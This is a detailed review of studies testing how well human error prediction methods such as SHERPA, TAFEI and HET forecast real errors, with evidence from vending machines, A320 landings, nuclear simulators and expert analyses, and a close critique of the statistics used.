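The table below compares the three groups, using results from several publications. The SHERPA column uses the 68% hit rate, Stanton and Stevenage's average of 15.4 false alarms and the 20% false alarm rate. The SI for the unaided group assumes the same 69 unobserved possible errors as for TAFEI. The MCCs are calculated from average counts, so they are only a guide to how a typical student did.

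| | Unaided | TAFEI, first session | SHERPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits (of 9) | 2.8 | 4.3 | about 6.1 |
| Misses | 6.2 | 4.7 | about 2.9 |
| False alarms | 1.8 | 1.5 | 15.4 |
| Hit rate | 31% | 48% | 68% |
| False alarm rate | 3% | 2% | 20% |
| Share of predictions that came true | 61% | 74% | 28% |
| SI | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| MCC | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.34 |

TAFEI and SHERPA have almost the same SI but produce very different lists, much like the invented analysts A and B. A typical TAFEI student handed in about six predictions, of which four came true, while a typical SHERPA student handed in more than 21, of which six came true. Compared with TAFEI, SHERPA produced 1.8 more hits and 13.9 more false alarms, or nearly eight extra false alarms for each extra hit. Students using SHERPA had a slightly lower MCC than those using no method, because so few of their predictions came true.

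Stanton and Baber attribute the difference to SHERPA being divergent and TAFEI convergent. Beginners are cautious, so with SHERPA they keep any error mode they cannot confidently rule out, and a few doubtful modes per step produce a long list. With TAFEI, an error that leaves the device's state unchanged, or that depends on something outside the device, has no obvious place in the table.

This explanation is plausible for SHERPA but incomplete for TAFEI, because the TAFEI table can also produce a long list if the analyst fills it in literally. In their chapter, Baber and Stanton work through changing the date on a digital watch. Their table has only four states, yet 11 of its 16 moves are illegal, since the wearer can press any button at any time. In the review, they expect consumer products generally to have a high proportion of illegal moves. A vending machine physically blocks some wrong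 moves, which shortens the list. Even so, students who marked only about six errors in a table with 78 cells were probably also using their own sense of what customers do.

There may therefore have been few false alarms partly because the students were cautious, and not only because of the method. If so, an analyst told to record every illegal move would produce more false alarms with TAFEI.

Someone redesigning a vending machine can check 21 possible errors in an afternoon and may well prefer SHERPA's six hits, despite the false alarms. But longer tasks produce more predictions. At the same rate, a procedure ten times as long would produce more than 200, about 150 of them false alarms, and a reviewer could easily stop taking them seriously.

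### What a method adds to unaided judgement

Stanton and Baber conclude from these experiments that structured methods predict errors better than heuristic judgement. They suggest that a semi-structured method reduces the load on the analyst's memory while leaving room for judgement. The students who used a method did predict more of the observed errors, but it is less clear which part of the method helped them.

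The TAFEI group received a finished task breakdown, a diagram of the machine's states and a form for recording predictions. The SHERPA group received the breakdown, the list of error modes and the form. The unaided group had none of these and relied on the classification of errors from the lecture. Any of the materials could account for the gain, as could the extra hour of training and practice. Stanton and Baber claim that unaided judgement is less productive "given equal" time, but the TAFEI students had three hours of training and the unaided students had two. Their figures also leave out the time the researchers spent preparing the breakdown and the diagram.

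The breakdown alone could have helped a good deal. Four of the nine observed errors were omissions: customers failed to put coins in, to press the letter on the keypad, to turn the handle or to pick up their change. A student who had only the breakdown and asked whether a customer might skip each step would have predicted all four, along with at least two errors that nobody made, failing to press the number and failing to pick up the item. Four hits and two false alarms give an SI of 0.71, almost as high as the TAFEI group's 0.73. The students may not have worked this way, but most of the TAFEI score can be reached without a table of state changes.

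SHERPA's average of six hits is harder to explain by omissions alone. The other observed errors were putting in the wrong coins or too little money, pressing the wrong letter or number, and pushing the flap too early. Error modes such as "right action on wrong object" and "mistimed" describe several of these. The list of error modes may therefore have added hits beyond those the breakdown suggested, along with many false alarms. An experiment that gave one group the breakdown alone, and another the breakdown with the error modes, would measure the contribution of each.

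The comparison is also a weak test of heuristic evaluation as practitioners use it. The unaided students had a psychological classification of errors instead of the usual 10 to 12 design principles, and the researchers scored each student separately instead of combining their findings. The earlier studies that Stanton and Baber cite give no clear ranking either. One found that user trials beat heuristics, another found the opposite, and a third ranked checklists above user trials and user trials above heuristics.

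The unaided students predicted few errors, but about six in ten of their predictions came true, more than twice the share for SHERPA. Stanton and Baber take the students' low hit rate as evidence that using the machine regularly is not enough without a method. The experiments had no group that knew a method but not the machine, so they cannot show how far a method helps an analyst who lacks experience with the device.

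*Error by design* and *Validating TAFEI* very probably report on the same unaided group, so there is less evidence than the number of publications suggests. Both describe 36 undergraduates aged 19 to 45, most commonly 20, of whom 24 were women, and their descriptions of the training and the purchase also match. Baber and Stanton give the heuristic group's accuracy as 27%, which matches neither 2.8 out of nine nor 2.8 out of 11. All the results concern one machine and one purchase, so a method that happened to suit that machine would look better than it generally is.

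### Practice, expertise and harder devices

The TAFEI students repeated their analysis twice, at intervals of a week. Their average number of hits rose from 4.3 to 5.4 in the second session and stayed there in the third, while SI rose from 0.73 to 0.78 and then 0.79. Stanton and Baber attribute the improvement to practice and conclude that beginners plateau early.

However, the students analysed the same machine each time, and before the second session they had immediate feedback that let them see the observed errors. Some of the improvement could therefore be memory, though surprisingly they still missed 3.6 of the nine errors on average. Perhaps they applied the method afresh instead of copying from memory, or paid little attention to the feedback. Either way, the gain of about one error is weak evidence of how they would have done on an unfamiliar machine.

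In their review, Baber and Stanton estimate that novices perform about 20% below experts. They compare novice hit rates of 48% for TAFEI and 68% for SHERPA with the experts' 67% and 80% at the ticket machine. The groups analysed different machines, so the gap could partly reflect how predictable each machine's errors were. The gap also depends on the doubtful expert figures. For TAFEI, the experts lead by 19 points if observers saw all 15 types of ticket machine error, and by 35 if they saw 12. For SHERPA, the experts would be eight points behind the novices on one reading and seven points ahead on the other.

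With SHERPA, the experts differed from the students much more in false alarms than in hits. Three of the experts' 12 predicted errors did not occur, compared with about 15 of a typical student's 21. This fits Stanton and Baber's view that beginners keep error modes to be on the safe side. Experience may help analysts rule out errors that won't occur more than it helps them identify those that will. This evidence is only suggestive, because there were two experts and errors at the ticket machine were grouped into broad types.

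Results on a more complicated device were much worse. Stanton and Young, in *What price ergonomics?*, trained eight people in each of several methods and compared their predictions with how 30 people used a radio-cassette machine. They measured validity with the phi coefficient, which equals the MCC for yes-or-no predictions. SHERPA scored 0.24, checklists 0.21 and heuristics 0.09. These scores are all low, and SHERPA did only slightly better than a simple checklist.

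Phi can reach 1 only if the analyst predicts exactly as many events as occur, so Stanton and Young also give the highest value each method could have reached with the number of predictions it produced. This maximum was 0.92 for SHERPA, 0.66 for checklists and 0.46 for heuristics. SHERPA achieved 26% of its maximum, checklists 31% and heuristics 19%, so on this basis checklists come first and heuristics are less far behind. The methods also predicted different aspects of use, which makes any ranking rough. Error predictions based on watching other people use the machine scored −0.14, worse than guessing, which suggests that part of the difficulty may lie in the device or in the small samples.

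Stanton and Young also estimate what such validity is worth in money. They multiply a method's validity by the profit expected from choosing a good design over an average one, then subtract the cost of prototypes and assessment. In their software example, the profit is $500,000 a year and the cost is $100,000. With these figures, SHERPA would bring in 0.238 × $500,000 − $100,000, or $19,000, while heuristics would lose $56,500. The formula relies on the simplifying assumption that a method captures a share of the profit equal to its validity coefficient. It does show that whether a weak method pays for itself depends on how much a good design is worth.

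Stanton and Baber, citing Stanton and Young's *Giving ergonomics away?* (2003), suspect that expertise matters more as devices become more complex. They expect experts to cope with complex systems and novices with simple ones, but doubt that a novice could analyse a complex system successfully. The vending machine and the radio-cassette machine fit this expectation. A proper test would need experts and novices to analyse the same simple device and the same complex one. Ergonomics has been slow to produce such tests. Stanton's *On the reliability and validity of, and training in, ergonomics methods* (2016) reviewed books on ergonomics methods and found very little change in how they report reliability and validity since he and Young had issued their challenge more than 15 years earlier. Baber and Young write in *Making ergonomics accountable* (2022) that the demand for acceptable reliability,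 routine in occupational psychology, is still somewhat alien to ergonomics.

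## Flight deck studies

Errors are harder to predict in cockpits than in ticket halls, because pilots train for years and few analysts have used the controls. A British-led research group tested several methods on an automatic landing in an Airbus A320 and scored the predictions against a survey of pilots. The work arose from a problem that aviation regulators took up in the 1990s.

### Why regulators wanted a method

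As aircraft became more reliable, human error became the main remaining risk to flight safety. Harris and colleagues estimated that up to 75% of recent accidents had a major human factors component. Automation made flying safer overall but introduced new kinds of error, and *Predicting pilot error* (Stanton, Salmon and colleagues, 2008) describes three of the resulting crashes. At Nagoya, the pilots of an Airbus A300 accidentally engaged the go-around mode, which makes the aircraft abandon its landing and climb, and could not disengage it. At Cali, a poorly designed flight management computer that did not check the logic of its inputs contributed to a Boeing 757 flying into terrain. Near Strasbourg, the crew of an A320 set an excessive rate of descent when they meant to set the angle of descent. The same control set both, and the display did little to distinguish them.

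In 1996 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a critical study of modern cockpits. One of its 51 recommendations was that, before certifying an aircraft type, the agency should require an evaluation of how easily the flight deck design leads crews into error. European authorities later joined the effort to write new rules and issued an interim policy in 2001.

Manufacturers would then need a way to show that their cockpits complied, and Harris and colleagues thought a formal error analysis would probably be the most feasible. Its users would include certification test pilots and design teams, who are not usually human factors specialists. According to HFIDTC (2003), a British defence research centre, the method also had to be easy to learn, easy to audit and compatible with existing certification procedures.

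The group focused on whether a method could identify errors rather than how probable each one was. Many people in the industry distrusted calculated error probabilities, and according to FAA guidance, nobody could reliably estimate the probability of crew error. An analyst who overlooked some errors would also underestimate the total probability of error.

### Errors that pilots reported

The 46 pilots in the survey flew for three British airlines and had an average of 6,832 flying hours on all types. Between them they reported 57 types of error during approach and landing. Some of these were very common:

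| Error | Had made it | Knew of a colleague who had |
|---|---|---|
| Turned the heading knob instead of the speed knob | 78% | 65% |
| Had the wrong barometric pressure set | 46% | 46% |
| Turned the speed knob the wrong way | 39% | 37% |
| Failed to monitor the glideslope and did not intercept it | 39% | 52% |
| Engaged approach mode too late | 28% | 30% |
| Forgot the landing gear until reminded | 20% | 37% |
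| Confused flight path angle with vertical speed | 9% | 13% |
| Moved the flap lever instead of the speed brake | 0% | 7% |

Only four of the 46 pilots said they had confused flight path angle with vertical speed, but the crew near Strasbourg made the same kind of mistake. How often pilots report an error is therefore a poor guide to how much it matters.

For errors with the speed knob, the second column, which covers reports about colleagues, is slightly lower than the first, even though a pilot flies with many colleagues. This is probably because pilots often correct these errors before anyone else notices. When a pilot forgets the landing gear "until reminded", by contrast, someone else always knows about it. Reports about colleagues therefore add most for errors that are easy to see.

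Harris and colleagues list 20 types of error that more than two pilots reported. The other 37 types, about two-thirds of the total, came from one or two pilots each or from written comments. Harris and colleagues do not say how many pilots received the questionnaire, so readers cannot tell whether pilots with errors to report were more likely to reply.

The studies treat all 57 error types as related to interface design, but the questionnaire asked pilots only whether they had made each error, not why. Design probably explains the confusion between the speed and heading knobs, but a pilot may set the wrong barometric pressure after mishearing a controller. A method for finding faults in a cockpit could reasonably leave out the second kind of error, but its score would be lower as a result.

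### Eight engineers using SHERPA

Harris and colleagues recruited eight graduate engineers aged 22 to 55 to predict errors with SHERPA. None was an expert in human factors or came from the aerospace industry. The engineers watched a demonstration on an in-car task and practised on another everyday task under supervision. They then received a finished HTA of the landing, the list of error modes and colour photographs of the controls and displays. They also saw the landing demonstrated on Microsoft Flight Simulator. Four weeks later, they repeated the analysis.

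The engineers' mean SI was 0.68 on the first occasion and 0.71 on the second. Harris and colleagues give a validity of about 0.6 in their text, which is lower than either mean. The table below shows each engineer's hit rate and the share of their predictions that matched a reported error, both calculated from the published counts.

| Analyst | Hit rate, first | Predictions matched, first | SI, first | Hit rate, second | Predictions matched, second | SI, second |
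|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 52% | 0.72 | 49% | 54% | 0.67 |
| 2 | 52% | 59% | 0.69 | 60% | 58% | 0.71 |
| 3 | 50% | 58% | 0.68 | 42% | 62% | 0.66 |
| 4 | 60% | 45% | 0.66 | 94% | 46% | 0.76 |
| 5 | – | 52% | 0.58 | 58% | 44% | 0.65 |
| 6 | 65% | 62% | 0.75 | 71% | 59% | 0.76 |
| 7 | 80% | 49% | 0.74 | 77% | 49% | 0.73 |
| 8 | 37% | 57% | 0.63 | 68% | 63% | 0.76 |

Analyst 5 has no hit rate for the first occasion because the counts in the published row are inconsistent with those in the other rows. The misses and correct rejections are each exactly 60 higher than the other rows imply, which suggests an arithmetic error. Correcting both would raise that analyst's SI from 0.58 to 0.65 and the group's mean from 0.68 to 0.69.

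The hit rates of the other seven ran from 37% to 80% on the first occasion, although all seven had the same training, task breakdown and photographs. Analyst 8 missed 66 of the reported errors and analyst 7 missed 21. Their SIs, 0.63 for analyst 8 and 0.74 for analyst 7, understate this difference because analyst 7 also raised more false alarms (86, against 29). A regulator that relied on a single analyst would not have known whether the list left out many errors or included many false alarms.

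On the first occasion, between 45% and 62% of each engineer's predictions matched an error that pilots had reported. Random predictions would have matched 28% of the time, because 28% of the possible errors in the engineers' grids were real, so the engineers did about twice as well as chance. Students who used SHERPA on the vending machine matched real errors with only 28% of their predictions, but this was nearly three times as good as chance, because only about one in ten possible errors there was real.

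The engineers' grids contain about 104 reported errors, although the pilots reported only 57 types. Harris and colleagues do not explain the difference, but repeated steps probably account for much of it. During the landing the pilot reduces the airspeed three times and moves the flaps four times, so one type of error can occur at several steps. An engineer who thought of an error involving the heading knob could have scored three hits with that one idea, and an engineer who imagined an error that no pilot reported could have raised several false alarms. The 104 entries therefore represent fewer than 104 separate judgements, which makes the individual scores less precise.

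The engineers made 1,023 predictions when they repeated the analysis, up from 895 the first time. The share that matched a reported error was 53% both times, so they had become more willing to list errors but no better at choosing them. Analyst 4 is the clearest case, with 36 more hits and 40 more false alarms. That engineer missed only six reported errors the second time, but made 214 predictions. Analysts 1, 3 and 7 had fewer hits than before. Most of the rise in the mean SI came from analysts 4 and 8, so this rise is weak evidence that practice helps engineers in general, even though scores on the two occasions correlated at about 0.7.

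Harris and colleagues reply that no authority would certify an aircraft based on one analyst's predictions, and that the eight lists together covered 52 of the 57 error types. They conclude that SHERPA could already be used to evaluate flight decks. The individual results support the narrower conclusion that a newly trained engineer typically found somewhat more than half of the errors that pilots reported, and that about half of the predictions matched nothing in the survey.

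### Four methods compared

The same research group developed the Human Error Template (HET), which has a single list of 12 error modes, specifically for certifying cockpits. According to HFIDTC, training people without a human factors background to use HET took about 90 minutes, compared with around three hours for SHERPA in a study of a car radio. The people trained in HET took 62 minutes on average to analyse a 32-step task.

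Stanton, Harris and colleagues (2006), in *Predicting design induced pilot error using HET (human error template)*, reported that HET outperformed SHERPA, human error HAZOP and HEIST on the landing task. *Predicting pilot error* compared the same four methods, using 37 undergraduates aged 19 to 21. Eight used HET, nine SHERPA, nine HAZOP and 11 HEIST. Each group had a lecture on human error, followed a worked example on a car radio and practised on the vending machine, where they could check their predictions against an expert's. Working alone, the students then analysed the landing, and did so again four weeks later. Some missed a session, so the researchers formed a core of six per group.

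Students using HET had the highest mean SI of any single method, at 0.66 on the first occasion and 0.65 on the second, while combining lists from all four methods gave 0.69. Their hit rates were very high, at 0.88 and 0.89. The false alarm rate follows from these figures:

False alarm rate = 0.88 + 1 − (2 × 0.66) = 0.56

On the second occasion, the students using HET predicted nearly nine in ten of the errors that pilots reported, but also more than half of those that no pilot reported, a false alarm rate of about 0.59. Students using HAZOP had a false alarm rate of 0.35 on the first occasion. HET's SI of 0.66 is slightly below the 0.68 that the engineers reached with SHERPA. The students and engineers differed in age and education, so this does not show that SHERPA is better, but it suggests that the choice of analyst matters at least as much as the choice between these two methods.

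A false alarm rate of 0.56 is hard to reconcile with the time the analysis took. Twelve error modes at 32 steps give 384 possible errors. Students who marked at least 56% of them, or about 215, would have had 62 minutes to write a description, an outcome and two ratings for each, which is about 17 seconds per error. In the developers' example, the analyst marks only four of the 12 modes for setting the speed. Either the students wrote very little about each error, or the researchers scored them against a shorter list of possible errors. A shorter list would mean fewer predictions, but the students would still have marked more than half of the errors that no pilot reported.

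Published scores for HET also differ. HFIDTC cites an earlier account of the landing study with SIs between 0.7 and 0.8, above the 0.66 reported elsewhere. The lower figures are safer to use because they come with a full description of the participants and scoring.

Even HET's lead over the other single methods is less certain than it appears, because the significance tests that Stanton and colleagues published compare each method with the combined lists, not with the other methods. SI did not differ significantly between HET and the combined lists, but the combined lists scored significantly higher than SHERPA and HEIST on both occasions and HAZOP on the first. This pattern is consistent with HET being the best of the four. However, each group had only about six students, so one unusually good analyst could change the order.

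### Whether an aviation-specific list helps

Stanton and colleagues think the most probable reason HET did best is that they developed its error modes partly from a review of civil aviation incidents. SHERPA, HAZOP and HEIST came from nuclear power and process control, and the researchers think those methods' lists of error modes may therefore omit errors that occur on flight decks. If this is right, every industry would benefit from developing its own list.

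The lists themselves give little support to this explanation. Four of HET's 12 modes concern timing and amount: "too early", "too late", "too much" and "too little". Another three cover doing the wrong task, using the wrong part of the interface and moving a control in the wrong direction. The rest are failing to carry out a step, leaving it incomplete, repeating it ("task repeated"), misreading information, and "other". None of the 12 modes mentions flying. All but "task repeated" and "other" have close counterparts in SHERPA, which has one mode for "too early" and "too late", called "mistimed", and one for "too much" and "too little". HFIDTC calls HET's modes generic and suggests using them in nuclear reprocessing, among other fields.

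SHERPA's error modes also cover the errors that pilots reported most often. Turning the heading knob instead of the speed knob is the right action on the wrong object, forgetting the landing gear is an omission, and engaging approach mode late is a mistimed action. Harris and colleagues, several of whom also helped to develop HET, describe SHERPA's list as well suited to airline pilots' work. A student who overlooked one of these errors with SHERPA did so even though the list included a mode for it.

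HET prompts the analyst more often than SHERPA. The part of the landing breakdown that Stanton and colleagues print has eight actions and nine checks. SHERPA offers ten error modes for each action and six for each check, or 134 prompts, while HET offers 12 modes at each of the 17 steps, or 204. HET also lets an analyst record that a pilot misread the flap setting during a check, whereas SHERPA's modes for checking do not include misreading. More prompts would raise both hits and false alarms, which fits HET's results well.

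The results for HEIST also indicate that an analyst with enough prompts, in this case a long series of questions, can reach a high hit rate on a flight deck task without a list made for aviation. HEIST originated in the nuclear industry, but on the second occasion its users, like those of HET, had a significantly higher hit rate than the combined lists.

The way the researchers chose HET's modes is a further problem. According to HFIDTC, they took candidate modes from existing methods, compared them with accident case studies and with errors that pilots had reported in a questionnaire about landing an A320 at New Orleans with the autoland system, and kept those that fitted. They almost certainly used the same survey later to score the predictions, so HET had been adjusted to the errors on which they tested it, an advantage the other three methods did not have.

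The size of this advantage is hard to judge. Fitting the list to one survey may not have helped HET much, because modes such as "wrong direction" are so broad. Dropping modes that matched no reported error could even have lowered HET's score, because it removed some easy correct rejections. But the test cannot show how HET would perform on errors that its developers had not seen. Testing that would require a survey from another aircraft or another phase of flight. The developers could also try HET on a ticket machine to find out whether aviation content helps at all. If HET still beat SHERPA there, its origin in aviation could not be the reason.

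### From student exercises to certification

Stanton and colleagues acknowledge that their convenience sample of inexperienced students was a significant limitation. They regard the students as a worst case and expect experts in aviation and error prediction to do better. This is plausible, especially for false alarms, which were much rarer among the two experts who analysed the ticket machine than among the students who analysed the vending machine. A test pilot would probably know which controls crews confuse but, unlike a student, might dismiss an error in the belief that no competent pilot would make it. Stanton and colleagues also suggest that domain expertise may be less critical than people assume. However, they had no expert group to test this, and Harris and colleagues expect analysts to need some knowledge of how to fly the aircraft or of its systems.

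Both studies also gave the analysts a finished HTA. In practice, someone at the manufacturer or the authority would have to write it, and Harris and colleagues concede that this may take a long time.

The researchers who developed HET also trained the students and reported the results, so they may have unintentionally taught their own method better than the other three. Stanton and colleagues also do not say whether the person who judged if a student's wording matched an error in the survey knew which method the student had used. These points do not show that the results are biased, but no independent team has yet confirmed them on another task.

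A certification decision would depend on how analysts rate errors as well as which errors they list, but the studies did not score the ratings. Under HET, part of the interface fails only if an error is rated high for both probability and criticality. In the SHERPA extract that Harris and colleagues publish, the heading-knob error is rated high for criticality but only medium for probability. With those ratings, an analyst using HET would pass the speed control despite correctly predicting an error that most of the pilots had made.

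The choice of task also limits the results. The landing was normal, with no failures, diversions or changes of plan. The crew at Nagoya, by contrast, were trying to get out of a mode they had never intended to enter. An HTA of a normal landing has no step for leaving the go-around mode, so nothing would prompt analysts who only work through its steps to ask whether a pilot could do it.

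## Tests on past accidents, in simulators and against expert analyses

Researchers can test error predictions for a vending machine by watching customers use it, but they cannot wait for an emergency at a reactor. For rare or dangerous tasks, they have compared predictions with reports of past accidents, the behaviour of crews in simulators, or an expert's analysis.

### Explaining accidents that have already happened

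In 1989 Whalley and Kirwan examined whether five error identification methods, including SHERPA, could account for the errors behind four incidents in the nuclear industry. Kennedy did the same with ten disasters in an unpublished 1995 study. Kirwan also compared methods in 1992, using qualitative criteria. No method was clearly best in any of the three comparisons, though SHERPA did well in each. In a 1998 review, *Human error identification techniques for risk assessment of high risk systems*, Kirwan outlined 38 approaches, sorted them by type and assessed which were viable.

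Stanton and Baber describe the few validation studies in this field, including Kirwan's, as "quite optimistic". However, even a perfect score on four incidents would not have ruled out a method that fails about half the time, because a method that can account for only 47% of incidents has a 5% chance of accounting for all four. With ten disasters, a method that can account for 74% has the same chance of accounting for all ten.

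Hindsight bias makes such scores even less convincing, because people who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how easily they could have foreseen it. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators believed that a relief valve had closed because a panel light had gone out, but the light showed only whether the valve had power, not whether it had moved. An analyst who knows this will readily write "wrong information obtained" beside the step of reading that light. A year before the accident, that step would have been one among hundreds, and an analyst would have had no reason to dwell on it. Knowing the outcome also affects scoring, because a vague prediction such as "operator misreads the panel" looks like a hit once the scorer knows which light mattered. A fairer test would use analysts who had never heard of the accident, give them only documents written before it, and include similar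 plants where nothing went wrong.

Tests on accidents also favour methods that produce long lists of predicted errors, because false alarms can't be counted from an accident report. An analyst who marked every SHERPA error mode at every step would account for almost any accident. This may partly explain SHERPA's good results, since it produced many false alarms in the vending machine test.

A newer method, the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System (Net-HARMS), passed a similar test. It covers risks across a whole organisation instead of one set of controls. In *Identifying risks and emergent risks across sociotechnical systems* (2018), the method's developers, Dallat, Salmon and Goode, compared their own predictions with accident data from the same field. They could identify almost all the risks that had featured in the accidents, but other people who later used Net-HARMS did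 far worse.

A method that does fairly well on past accidents may not do as well on future ones. Moura (2014), in *Human error analysis*, argues that the exact interactions of people, technology and organisation that lead to a disaster are very hard to predict and unlikely to recur, because they depend heavily on the work situation. This is a strong objection to testing whether a method can reproduce a whole chain of events, but a weaker one to testing it on single errors, such as turning the wrong knob, which many people make in much the same way.

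Stanton and Baber repeat a complaint by Stanton and Stevenage that earlier validation studies typically had only one to three people using each method, and that some relied on subjective ratings instead of comparing predictions with actual errors. *Error by design* includes Stanton and Baber's own ticket machine study among those with very small samples.

In the flight deck results, the hit rates of any two of the seven engineers with usable figures differed by an average of 17 percentage points on the first SHERPA analysis. If one engineer had used SHERPA and another had used an equally good method, the researchers would probably have seen a sizeable difference between the methods that was really a difference between the engineers.

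### Nuclear crews in a simulator

In a simulator, researchers can write down their predictions before a staged emergency begins, so hindsight can't influence them. Researchers have tested Erik Hollnagel's Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM) this way. According to the reference entry *Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM)*, it groups error modes under timing, duration, sequence, object, force, direction, distance and speed. These categories overlap heavily with SHERPA's error modes for actions.

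Hollnagel, Kaarstad and Lee (1999), in *Error mode prediction*, used CREAM to predict the erroneous actions of professional nuclear operators using different alarm systems in a full-scope simulator, a replica of a complete control room. They reported that the predictions were correct in more than 70% of cases. Stanton and Baber give the figure as a 68.6% match between predicted and actual outcomes, but do not define a match.

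An analyst's score depends heavily on what counts as a correct prediction. Suppose a scenario has 100 points where operators could go wrong, and they do so at 20. An analyst who predicts errors at 20 points and is right about 10 has predicted half of the errors, and half of those predictions came true. If the 70 points where the analyst correctly expected no error also count, the score is 80%. An analyst who predicted no errors at all would also score 80%. The figure of about 70% therefore should not be compared with the hit rates from the ticket machine or the flight deck.

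Hollnagel and colleagues also found that the coverage of their predictions depended critically on how comprehensive the task analysis was. Analysts who write their own task analysis will therefore probably miss more errors than the participants in the vending machine and flight deck studies, who received one.

A follow-up at the Halden laboratory in Norway, *A Simulator Study of CREAM to Predict Cognitive Errors* (2003), had a stricter design. The researchers chose two rather difficult fault scenarios and ran each 15 times with different operators. At several points in each scenario, they predicted which type of cognitive error was most likely if one occurred. A separate team then classified the errors operators actually made, using videotapes, eye-tracking records, the operators' spoken commentary and an expert's running commentary. That team had no substantive knowledge of the experiment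 or of CREAM, so it could not favour the predictions.

Some predictions came true, but the results were generally less encouraging than in the earlier Halden study. The researchers found problems with both CREAM and the data, and concluded that this kind of analysis needed more development before it could be reliable and valid. The independent scoring may explain part of the drop, but the scenarios were also difficult, so the two studies do not show how much results improve when the scorer is not independent.

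Predicting the type of error "were one to occur" avoids penalising the analyst when nobody errs, which helps with rare errors. But it doesn't predict whether an error will happen, which is usually what a designer wants to know first. The score also depends on how common each type of error is. If half of all errors concern timing, an analyst who always predicts a timing error will be right half the time. If only two of the 15 operators err at a given point, and they err in different ways, no single prediction can match both.

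Researchers later used the Halden simulator for a larger project, the International HRA Empirical Study. Human reliability analysis (HRA) identifies possible errors and estimates how probable they are. Fourteen licensed crews worked through accident scenarios, and teams of analysts predicted how they would perform. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the overall lessons in 2014. With one exception, only one team applied each method, so it was hard to separate the quality of a method from the skill of the team using it. The project had better evidence of what crews do than the early accident studies, but it also had too few analysts.

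### Agreement with an expert's analysis

Simulators are expensive, and they do not exist for most organisations as a whole. Recent studies of methods that analyse entire organisations have used an expert's analysis as the standard. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors and Ergonomics*, tested three such methods:

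- Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control. As *Towards a Novel Approach to Railway Safety* (2025) explains, the analyst maps the people, organisations and automated systems that control a process, identifies control actions that would be unsafe, and works out how each could come about.
- The Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork Broken Links method (EAST-BL) starts from a network of tasks, people and information. The analyst breaks the links one at a time and asks what would go wrong if, say, a message did not arrive.
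- Net-HARMS starts from an HTA and applies a list of failure modes adapted from SHERPA. The analyst then looks for "emergent" risks, which arise when failures in different tasks combine.

Participants used the three methods on two occasions, and Hulme and colleagues scored the results with signal detection measures. Reliability and validity were weak to moderate for all three. Participants found the most risks with STPA, but the methods did not differ significantly, so the longer list was not clearly more accurate.

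*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* classes a Matthews coefficient of roughly 0.2 to 0.5 as weak to moderate. Suppose there are 200 possible risks, and an expert and a participant each list 40. A participant picking at random would match about eight of the expert's risks. A coefficient of 0.2 corresponds to about 14 matches and 0.5 to 24. Participants in this range have learned something from the method, but between 40% and 65% of the risks they list are not on the expert's list, and they miss the same share of the expert's risks.

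Methods for explaining accidents after the event have produced similar results. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* describes a 2021 study in which the same research group compared participants' analyses of an accident with expert ones. The correlations were again weak to moderate for all three methods, below the 0.8 that the researchers considered acceptable. Gonçalves Filho and colleagues instead assessed validity by comparing two methods with each other. In four independent analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry *Sewol*, the overlap between the causes found with the two methods was as low as 8%. Low overlap may be weak evidence of inaccuracy, because two methods designed to find different kinds of cause can both be right.

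Agreement with an expert is weaker evidence than agreement with events because the Matthews coefficient is a correlation, and two correlations only loosely determine a third. If a participant's predictions correlate with the expert's at *a*, and the expert's correlate with events at *b*, the participant's correlation with events lies within *ab* ± √[(1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)].

| Participant with expert | Expert with events | Participant with events: possible range | If the participant knows only what the expert knows |
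|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.28 to 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.12 to 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.50 to 1.00 | 0.25 |

The extremes are unlikely in practice. The last column is a better guide for beginners who learned the method from the expert and know nothing else about the task. Even in that column, a participant who agrees strongly with a good expert predicts events noticeably less well than either figure of 0.8 suggests. The value of *b* for an expert analysis is unknown unless someone has compared the analysis with events, and a researcher who could make that comparison would have less need of the expert. Unlike a record of events, though, an expert can include serious risks that have not yet happened.

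### When the expert's list is too short

Dallat, Salmon and Goode tested Net-HARMS again in 2023, this time with other people as analysts. *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System* compares the analyses of two groups of participants with an expert analysis that Dallat and Salmon wrote and subject-matter experts reviewed. Individual participants in both groups performed poorly, but combining their analyses improved validity significantly.

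The 2023 result is much worse than the 2018 one, in which the developers of Net-HARMS, Dallat, Salmon and Goode, identified "almost all" the accident risks. The two studies used different standards, accident data in 2018 and an expert analysis in 2023, but they also used different analysts. The 2018 result shows how well Net-HARMS can work when its designers use it, so the 2023 result is a better guide for an organisation that plans to train its own staff.

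The researchers also asked subject-matter experts to assess the participants' false alarms, and concluded that these may be credible risks. If so, the participants did better than their scores indicated, and the expert analysis was incomplete, even though the method's inventors had produced it and other experts had reviewed it.

Adding participants' credible predictions to the expert's list of risks does not always raise a participant's score. Suppose that the expert lists 40 risks and a participant lists 30, of which 15 match. Reviewers then accept 10 of the participant's 15 false alarms as credible, so the share of the participant's predictions that are good rises from 50% to 83%. If the researchers add those 10 risks to the expert's list, the participant's hit rate also rises, from 15 in 40 (38%) to 25 in 50 (50%). But if ten participants have the same results and each contributes 10 different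 risks, the list grows to 140, of which each participant has found only 25 (18%). Each participant then has 5 false alarms instead of 15, but 115 misses instead of 25.

"Credible" is as easy a standard to meet here as it is in SHERPA. A risk can also seem obvious once it is written down, much as an accident can seem predictable in hindsight. Researchers could check for this by pairing tasks and failure modes at random and mixing the resulting risks in without telling the reviewers. If the reviewers accepted 70% of the participants' false alarms and 60% of the random entries, their approval would be only weak evidence that the false alarms were real risks.

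### Healthcare

The Nuffield Trust's *Error reduction in medicine* (2017) reviews methods from other dangerous industries for possible use in healthcare. It notes that tools for investigating adverse events already exist, but that it is unclear how far anyone uses them to find effective remedies. Clinicians and researchers have since applied SHERPA to many procedures, but have seldom checked its predictions against errors observed among staff. For example, the list that the carpal tunnel surgeons agreed on is the same kind of evidence as the expert analyses above.

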